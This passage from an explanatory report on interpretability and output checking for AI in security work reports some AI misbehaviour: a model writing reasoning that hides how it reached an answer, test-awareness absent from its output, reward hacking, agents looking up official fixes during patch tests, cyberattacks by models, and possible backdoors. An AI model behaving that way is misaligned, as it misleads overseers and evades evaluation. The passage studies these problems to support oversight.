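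A summary could fall anywhere between these two extremes. Li and colleagues point out that it may leave out hesitation, backtracking and corrections, which a reader needs to judge how well supported a conclusion is. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that weren't in the trace. They did not measure how often these problems occur.

A summary also makes an omission harder to interpret. If the bank's summary doesn't mention the old function, the model may never have mentioned it, or the summariser may have dropped it. The bank can't compare the summary with the raw trace, and it can't edit the trace to see whether the answer changes. A faithfulness score that the provider measured on raw traces doesn't apply to the summaries.

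Providers have reason to withhold raw traces, because competitors could use them to train their own models and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators and accredited researchers. Without the traces, outsiders can't reproduce the monitorability scores that developers publish. Those scores are also hard to compare, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different definitions and tests.

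The part of the hint test that compares answers still works because it doesn't require a trace or a summary of one. The bank can replace the old function with a safe version and see whether unsafe queries become less common.

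## Examining the computation inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations and look there for the cause of an output, instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. In the bank's case, they would examine the activations at the point where the model outputs either the placeholder, which makes the database query safe, or the quotation mark. Researchers have three main methods for doing this.

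| Method | What it would test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a classifier tell from the activations whether the name in the query comes from a user? | The activations contain this information | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change the probability of the placeholder? | They can affect this output | Whether they matter at their normal strength, and by what route |
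| Attribution graph | Which internal steps connect the name in the file to the placeholder? | A hypothesis about the route, to be tested by intervention | Any step the graph can't represent |

### Reading a concept from the activations

To build a probe, a researcher labels many pieces of code according to whether the value in the query comes from a user. The researcher runs each piece through the model and records the activation vector $a$ at one layer. The probe then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

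$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for user-supplied values and close to 0 for the rest. A simpler version subtracts the average activation of one group from the average of the other and checks how far a new activation points in that direction. Both versions rely on what Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, call the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations.

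It is easy to read too much into an accurate probe. Suppose the activation at the unfinished line contains just two numbers. The first, $u$, is 1 if the name comes from a user and 0 otherwise. The second, $s$, is 1 if the rest of the file uses placeholders and 0 otherwise. Later layers turn these into the log-odds of the placeholder:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.2\,s - 1.1$$

The placeholder then has a probability of 0.75 when $s$ is 1 and 0.25 when $s$ is 0. The formula doesn't include $u$, so the model would make the same choice for a fixed value that the programmer had typed in. A probe for $u$ would still be right every time, so someone might wrongly conclude that the model writes safe queries because it detects untrusted input.

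It is easy to mistake information that can be read from activations for information the model uses, because activations contain a great deal about the context, some of which matters only for later tokens or not at all. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If most files that handle user input also use placeholders, a probe trained to detect $u$ may be detecting $s$ instead.

### Changing an activation

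An intervention can separate the two. Changing $u$ from 1 to 0 leaves the placeholder's probability at 0.75, while changing $s$ from 1 to 0 lowers it to 0.25. In a real model, researchers might set part of an activation to its average value, copy it from a run on a different prompt, or add a multiple of some direction $v$:

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

Adding a direction in this way is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets how hard the researcher pushes.

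Pushing an activation hard can produce behaviour that the activation never causes at its normal strength. It can also damage the model generally, changing outputs for reasons unrelated to that activation, so researchers should compare the result with equally strong pushes in random directions. A null result is also ambiguous, because if two components could each produce the placeholder alone, disabling one changes nothing, just as deleting one of the two unsafe passages from the bank's prompt left the query unsafe.

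### Why single neurons are hard to read

Probes and interventions test concepts that researchers have already thought of. To find a mechanism they didn't expect, they need to break the model's computation into parts they can interpret. The obvious parts are its neurons. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process each position separately.

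Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents SQL as (1, 0), user input as (0, 1) and French text as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to SQL and French, and the second to user input and French, so neither has a single meaning.

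A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It has many more features than the layer has neurons, and it learns to rebuild each activation $x$ from a few of them. If $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, training in the standard version minimises

$$\Bigl\|x - \sum_i f_i d_i\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Given the activation (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could use French at strength 1, or SQL and user input at strength 0.7 each. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for French and $1.4\lambda$ for the pair, so the autoencoder picks French. If the text was a database query containing user input, French is the wrong answer, and we can't detect the mistake from the reconstruction because it is perfect.

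A transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an MLP's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow how one feature affects the next.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic used this idea to trace individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version trained for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of about 235 were active per token. Its normalised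 reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a transcoder gives an approximate copy of it. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts whose next token the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the copy would probably match more often on ordinary text.

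To study one prompt, the team corrects the copy by adding "error nodes", which make up for the transcoder's errors, and by fixing the attention weights at the values the original model computed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected copy behaves identically to the original, but only on that input. The corrections guarantee this, so the match isn't evidence that the features describe how the original works.

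The attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output. Each connection's strength is the source feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. In a hypothetical graph for the bank's query, a feature that promotes placeholders might receive 3 from "an earlier query uses a placeholder", 1 from "this value comes from a user" and 1 from an error node, which would leave a fifth of its input unexplained.

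*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours. Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this on the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

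Another of their cases concerns whether a model's written reasoning is true. The graph indicated that Haiku had started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, although its written working appeared to reach the answer step by step.

These examples are all cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also warn that finding no problem with this method would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

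### What the graphs leave out

The bank's query could easily fall among the other three-quarters. Because the method fixes the attention weights, it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, that attention found the earlier name because it followed the same word. If the bank's model copied its style from an old query two hundred lines up, the graph would likewise omit why attention found that query.

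Error nodes can hide parts of the computation. When the team gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

The graphs also show only active features. A model might write an unsafe query because something suppressed a feature that would have promoted the placeholder, and that feature would be missing from the graph. Comparing graphs for two nearly identical prompts, one that leads to the safe query and one to the unsafe query, can reveal the missing feature.

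Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. An investigator who disabled one feature for string-built queries might therefore leave many others with nearly the same function. The team grouped related features by hand to address this, which takes time and adds human judgement.

The graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by intervening on the original model. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably over later layers.

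### Results and criticisms in 2026

The most damaging criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns the tests that are supposed to show they work. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. On real activations, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activity patterns were partly random.

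| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing outputs through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained features may still be meaningful, because the artificial activations may differ from real ones and both versions may have picked up something useful. But a vendor that reported an interpretability score of 0.90 would have shown very little.

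Circuits built from features have a similar weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a study in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of 0.21, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour being studied. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so even the part that researchers could interpret depended on a part they could not explain.

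Some replacements copy their models much more closely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 18-layer model. But the 98.7% comes from a narrow set of prompts about agent memory, while Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easy cases. A bank would therefore have to measure the match on its own code.

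Other researchers question whether neurons needed untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and that a neuron that looks jumbled usually has one job that has grown into related areas. Cammarata recalls a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting the two ends of a neuron's range separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

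Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. This supports the view that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed. But a neuron with one clear function may have had no effect on a particular output.

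A different approach translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, this happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

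The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. According to the commentary, the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, and the bank would have to do the same. A description such as "matching the file's habit of joining strings" is generated text, so the bank would still need an intervention to show that this habit affected the query.

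### Finding and changing code security inside a model

Several teams have looked for information about code security in a model's activations. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found that they could distinguish vulnerable from secure code more accurately using the model's activations than using standard prompting methods. A model can therefore contain information about a vulnerability that its answers don't reflect. A probe can read this information, but it doesn't necessarily affect the output, since models that have it still generate vulnerable code.

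If a probe examines a finished function, the unsafe line is already in the context, so the result does not show what information the model could have used when it chose the quotation mark. To learn that, the bank would need to probe the activations just before that token.

Yu and colleagues then used the internal signals to adjust next-token probabilities, which made the generated code less vulnerable without making it less functional. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) steers the model along the direction given by the difference between its average activations for secure and insecure code. It also compares these directions across programming languages.

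The clearest published numbers are in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026). Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python samples from Llama 3.1 8B and used them to locate the layers and attention heads connected with security. Attention heads are the attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. Taking both samples in each pair from the same model was sensible, because a probe might otherwise separate two authors' styles instead of safe and unsafe code.

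Steering only towards security could make a model write code that is safe because it does nothing. Yan and Yao's method, DuoSteer, therefore steers the chosen heads towards both security and correctness. Across five types of vulnerability, it reduced the vulnerability rate by 26.9% on average and improved functional correctness by 7.5%. DuoSteer also did better than prompting and supervised fine-tuning.

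If that were a relative reduction, the same improvement would lower the bank's rate of unsafe queries from 25% to about 18%. The bank would still have to check every query. The result is also better evidence about how to change the model than about why it wrote a particular line. Adjusting an attention head to favour security can prevent an unsafe query even if something other than that head would have caused it. Likewise, in the earlier test on vulnerability verdicts, an intervention changed some verdicts without showing how the model normally reached them.

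Studying a model's internals can also show that a safety measure is weaker than it looks. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, including cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A company that tested such a model only with questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

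### Cost, choice of method and access

Once someone has labelled examples, probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect it efficiently enough for real-time use.

Attribution graphs take much more time and money. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder can require considerable expense and effort up front. When the method works, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, and checking it can take longer. Spending that much time might be reasonable after a serious breach, but not in an operations centre that has a few minutes for each of thousands of alerts.

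The choice of tool also affects which features and steps an analysis finds. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined these into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but may have hidden real steps in the computation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders that perform similarly may contain different features.

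Anthropic has also revised the J-lens, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data from some positions corrupted the original version's readings, and that a new version finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably. An investigator who reports what a model "represented" should therefore name the tool and version, and preferably confirm the finding with an intervention.

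Customers of closed models can't run any of these tests because they have no access to the activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. The bank could use it on an open-weight model that writes the same unsafe query, but it couldn't test whether the hosted model produces the query by the route the graph proposes.

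### Full explanations or partial ones

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks specific safety problems, measures progress on them, and tries simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering before designing complicated ones. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

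Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to mainly try to fully understand models' mechanisms but now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems.

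*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of fully understanding the mechanism, arguing that this makes it much easier to work out what is going on. It points to progress in finding simpler circuits that match the model's behaviour more rigorously. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simple tools on a metric, only work that improves the metric will survive, even if nobody understands the model any better.

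Both sides have a point, but most security teams need something closer to the pragmatic approach. A bank that wants to catch unsafe queries needs a detector that catches the ones its code scanner misses. It can measure that directly, without understanding the whole model. But neither a detector nor a method that only improved the code would explain why DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned Tibet.

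Even there, a partial explanation might rule out some of the possible causes. CrowdStrike found the same pattern in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and this model would be much easier to study. A researcher could find the direction in which the word "Tibet" moves the model's activations, add that direction to its activations on prompts that don't mention Tibet, and count the answers that contain vulnerable code. If this direction increased the count more than random directions of the same size did, the researcher could check whether it also caused bad behaviour outside coding, as the emergent misalignment explanation predicts. Shone and Dunlap's neuron-by-neuron comparison of fine-tuned models with their originals could then help show what DeepSeek's training had changed.

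## Whether checking the output can replace explaining it

Researchers with access to a model's internals can still explain only some of its outputs, and most security teams don't have that access. But a reviewer at the bank can reject the customer lookup because it pastes a name straight into the database command, without knowing why the model wrote it that way. If other outputs are as easy to judge, teams could put their effort into checking them instead of trying to explain them.

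The argument for doing so is short:

1. A security decision needs a correct output.
2. People can check some outputs without knowing how the model produced them.
3. For those outputs, the decision therefore needs no explanation of the model.

The second step is true of some outputs. The argument's weak point is the word "correct", because the conclusion follows only if the check covers everything the decision depends on.

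### Exploits, patches and proofs

Suppose a model's output identifies the bank's customer search as open to SQL injection and includes a name that should trigger it. An engineer types the name into an isolated copy of the system, and the search returns every customer instead of one. This test confirms the flaw even if the model's answer was a guess.

Checks like this matter more as models report more bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which the security company's engineers used OpenAI's models to find hundreds of bugs in open-source software in the first week. Maintainers then have to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms. A working exploit quickly confirms that a vulnerability is real, but a failed exploit is much weaker evidence of a false alarm, since the engineer may have set up the test copy differently from the live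 system.

Patches are harder to check. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which researchers ran AI-written patches for 112 real bugs against the tests that each project's developers had added with their own fix. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only about 61%.

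One of the bugs was in the programming language PHP. A good patch repaired the faulty logic, while a bad one raised an error whenever an input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls PHP is supposed to handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests, and the bad patch failed only the test that came with the real fix. With a new vulnerability, nobody has written that test yet, so a team has to understand the bug well enough to write it.

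The measured success rate depends heavily on the check. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to patch six complex vulnerabilities, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports that 26.0% succeeded when the fix had to span several parts of the code. Trail of Bits reviewed the same study and found that, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix, 86% of patches blocked the supplied exploit. It also found that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test, so 26.0% may be too low for normal use. But 86% is much too high, as Trail of Bits acknowledges, because a patch can block one exploit and leave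 the flaw in place.

Wheeler also cites PatchBench, which covers a wider range of vulnerabilities in C and C++ and checks that the software still works. The best agent tested fixed 59% of the vulnerabilities. 1Password, the password-manager company behind the disputed study, has since published all 6,480 generated patches. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* says the next question is whether stronger verification would change the results.

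Stronger verification takes time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that a reviewer who understands a complex patch well enough to judge it could often have written one. In such cases people can check the output, but the model has saved them little work.

A machine-checked proof is a much stronger check than a test, which tries only a few inputs. For the customer lookup, a programmer could state the property that no name, whatever characters it contains, can change the structure of the query. The model would write a proof that covers every name, and a separate program would verify each step, so nobody would have to explain how the model found the proof.

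But the bank still has to decide what "secure" means for each function. The lookup could satisfy the proven property and still show any employee any customer's records if nobody specified who may use it. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that specifications never perfectly capture what people want. Modern programs also depend on other organisations' systems, whose code the programmer can't see, so a proof about the whole system must rely on simplifications that may be dangerous.

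### When there is nothing to test

When a model closes an alert, it supplies no exploit to run and no code to inspect. An analyst can check the verdict only by repeating the investigation the team wanted to avoid. Tsegai and colleagues found that missed attacks are associated with incomplete searches, so the model may never have retrieved the record that would overturn its verdict.

Checking who carried out an attack is harder still. Suppose a model attributes a break-in at the bank to a criminal group because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools and the attackers worked similar hours. Another group could have bought or imitated the tools, and nobody can rerun the attack to find out. The attribution might be confirmed years later by an arrest, or it might never be confirmed.

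Explaining the model's computation wouldn't settle either case. An analyst who knew exactly which activations had produced the group's name would still not know whether the group carried out the attack. To judge that, the analyst needs evidence about the attack, such as log entries, malware samples, and anything that makes other suspects less likely.

People often use "explanation" to mean both a justification of the output and an account of how the model produced it, which confuses the debate. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes coding assistants for often describing what their code does but not why it suits the project, which alternatives they considered or what trade-offs they made. A developer can use such reasons to judge the code even if they don't faithfully describe how the model produced it. For example, if the assistant claims that a library function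 already escapes quotation marks, the developer can look the function up.

### A strong-looking password from a predictable source

Passwords are a problem for the first step of the argument, because no password is correct in itself. A password is good if an attacker can't guess it, which depends on how someone chose it.

For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the AI security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the message "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. The passwords mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols, and password-strength calculators rated one at around 100 bits. But the 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. No password contained the same character twice, although a random 16-character password would avoid repeats only about one time in six.

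Irregular measured the passwords' unpredictability as entropy. If a character takes its possible values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A random choice from 70 characters has $\log_2 70 \approx 6.13$ bits, so 16 random characters have about 98. In Claude's 50 passwords, the first character was G 26 times, k nine times, g seven times, and x, T, K and j twice each. Its entropy was therefore

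$$0.52(0.94) + 0.18(2.47) + 0.14(2.84) + 4 \times 0.04(4.64) \approx 2.08$$

The entropies of all the positions add up to about 27 bits, or roughly 130 million possibilities. An attacker who had stolen a database of passwords protected by a simple hash could try that many in seconds on a standard computer. An online service that limits login attempts would be much harder to attack this way.

Even the 27-bit estimate is too high, because adding up the positions treats them as independent, when in these passwords one character often determines the next. Entropy is also an average, and an attacker would start with the most likely password. Guessing `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` first would have been right in 18 of the 50 cases.

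For GPT-5.2, Irregular estimated the entropy from the model's own token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface partly reveals. A 20-character password that should have had more than 120 bits of entropy had only about 20 bits, or around a million possibilities. One character, a 2, had a probability of 99.7%. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, Claude's most common password still came up twice in ten tries.

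Checking for duplicates wouldn't catch every weak password generator. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords and keys, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. The GPT-5 family never repeated one, but 52% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained the pair `7!`, thousands of times the rate expected by chance. GitGuardian then examined 34 million passwords from GitHub and classified about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as generated by language models. It concludes that the problem is not widespread.

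The bank therefore can't establish that a password is safe by inspecting it. It needs to know where the password came from, which doesn't require explaining the model. A log showing that the coding agent called the operating system's secure random generator would be enough, if the agent used the result unchanged. The bank shouldn't assume that the agent called the generator. In Irregular's tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called a secure generator when the researchers asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote one itself when they asked it to "suggest" one.

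### Rudin and London

These cases reflect an older disagreement about whether people should rely on systems they can't understand. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read. Rudin argues that an explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. When something goes wrong, the user also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

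Some explanations contain too little information to be wrong. Rudin gives the example of a map showing which parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. The map was essentially the same whether it was meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

A readable model also makes it easier to add outside knowledge. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the model, they would know to weigh the crime separately. Similarly, an analyst with a readable alert-scoring model could see that it has no information about a security test planned for that night.

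The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demonstrated reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons, meanwhile, harmed breast cancer patients by relying on a plausible explanation. They removed as much tissue as possible because they thought this made recurrence less likely, until trials showed that it didn't. London concludes that when causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if they are less accurate.

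These positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin says the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth, while London addresses cases where it is real. London's argument gives no reason to choose a black box when a readable model is just as accurate, and Rudin's advice doesn't help with tasks such as writing code, where no readable model comes close.

They differ more clearly over what a readable model is good for. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide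 who needs that care.

The point about the network is fair, but somebody had to notice the problem first. A security team could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the bank's analysts respond to alerts on its payment servers within minutes, so they rarely become serious incidents. A model trained on the outcomes might learn to treat these alerts as safe to ignore. It would score well on past data, but its accuracy would fall sharply once the bank relied on it.

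Other writers on medicine defend explanations on more practical grounds. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of prejudice by noting that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to take the preference seriously. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that explanations added afterwards only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI.

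London would allow a system only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, and would keep auditing it afterwards. This standard is demanding in security work. A team can meet it for generated patches if it has good tests, but that is much harder for alert triage, where nobody can readily count the attacks among the closed alerts. Attackers, unlike pneumonia, also change their behaviour to get past a test.

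Security practitioners mostly ask for evidence with each fix. Richter (2026), in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, calls for both transparency and verification before AI repairs systems by itself. Pogorelec suggests asking vendors whether their success rate includes the maintainers' own tests, whether the agent could look up the official fix, what the prompt said about building and testing the code, and how they counted timeouts. Access to the official fix matters because one agent in the Northwestern study found it online within its first four tool calls. The prompt matters because success on the C and C++ bugs rose by 20 points when the researchers told the agent how to build and test the code.

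### Whether explanations help reviewers

All this assumes that people make better decisions when they have an explanation. Security staff have doubts about that. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife. About 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

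| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong facts caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Time per fact | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but they hide a large difference in the errors. The third row follows from the first two. If $a$ is the share of facts that people accepted, $c$ is the share they judged correctly, and 30% of the facts were wrong, then the share of wrong facts they accepted is

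$$\frac{a - c + 0.3}{0.6}$$

For the group with explanations, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 60%. They rarely rejected a true claim, which kept their overall score up, but they missed more than half of the false ones. That is a bad tradeoff in security work if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

However, the explanations were rather one-sided. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each fact, whether or not it was true, and told participants that they would see a different AI's assessment of whether the answer was correct. Some explanations contradicted the false fact anyway. The result is therefore best as evidence about explanations that defend a given verdict, which a "why did you close this alert?" button may well produce.

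In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They showed 125 people an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. They chose participants who would usually be unable to solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
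|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. The table doesn't support this for traces, which made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, while showing arguments both for and against lowered it by about seven. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

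People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI's answer in 83% of cases and the raw trace in only 56.5%, although the argument came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning contained errors.

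Some studies are more positive. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about how far one party should trust another, and their accuracy was 29% higher with a model's explanations than without. But if the model was usually right, any explanation that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their accuracy. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations made software engineers trust an AI reviewer more, but acknowledges that testing whether they catch its mistakes would require a different experiment.

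An explanation seems to help most when it makes the answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. People also relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The bank could use both findings by having analysts record their own verdict on an alert before showing them the log entries the model retrieved. A written justification of the model's verdict would probably do more harm than good.

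### What a passed check leaves open

A check covers only the output being reviewed. Replacing the unsafe query with a safe one fixes that query, but the reviewer at the bank still doesn't know whether the model has written the same fault elsewhere or will write it again.

The unsafe line would look the same whatever caused it, but the bank's response should depend on the cause. If an old function in the file led the assistant to write the line, every file with a similar function is at risk, and the bank should clean those up. If the provider changed the model in May, the bank should recheck what the assistant has written since then. If the model learned the pattern from public code, a competitor's model may have learned it too, so changing providers may not help.

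More checking can partly make up for not knowing the cause. The bank can scan all its code for the same pattern, and with an open-weight model it can use BEAVER to bound how often a given prompt leads to a violation. But someone has to specify the pattern first, and a scanner that looks for strings pasted into database queries won't find the same mistake in a command that deletes files.

Checking the output also can't establish whether a fault was an accident. A careless training example and a deliberate backdoor could produce the same vulnerable line of code. The bank could delete the line either way, but it would want to stop using the supplier only if the fault was deliberate.
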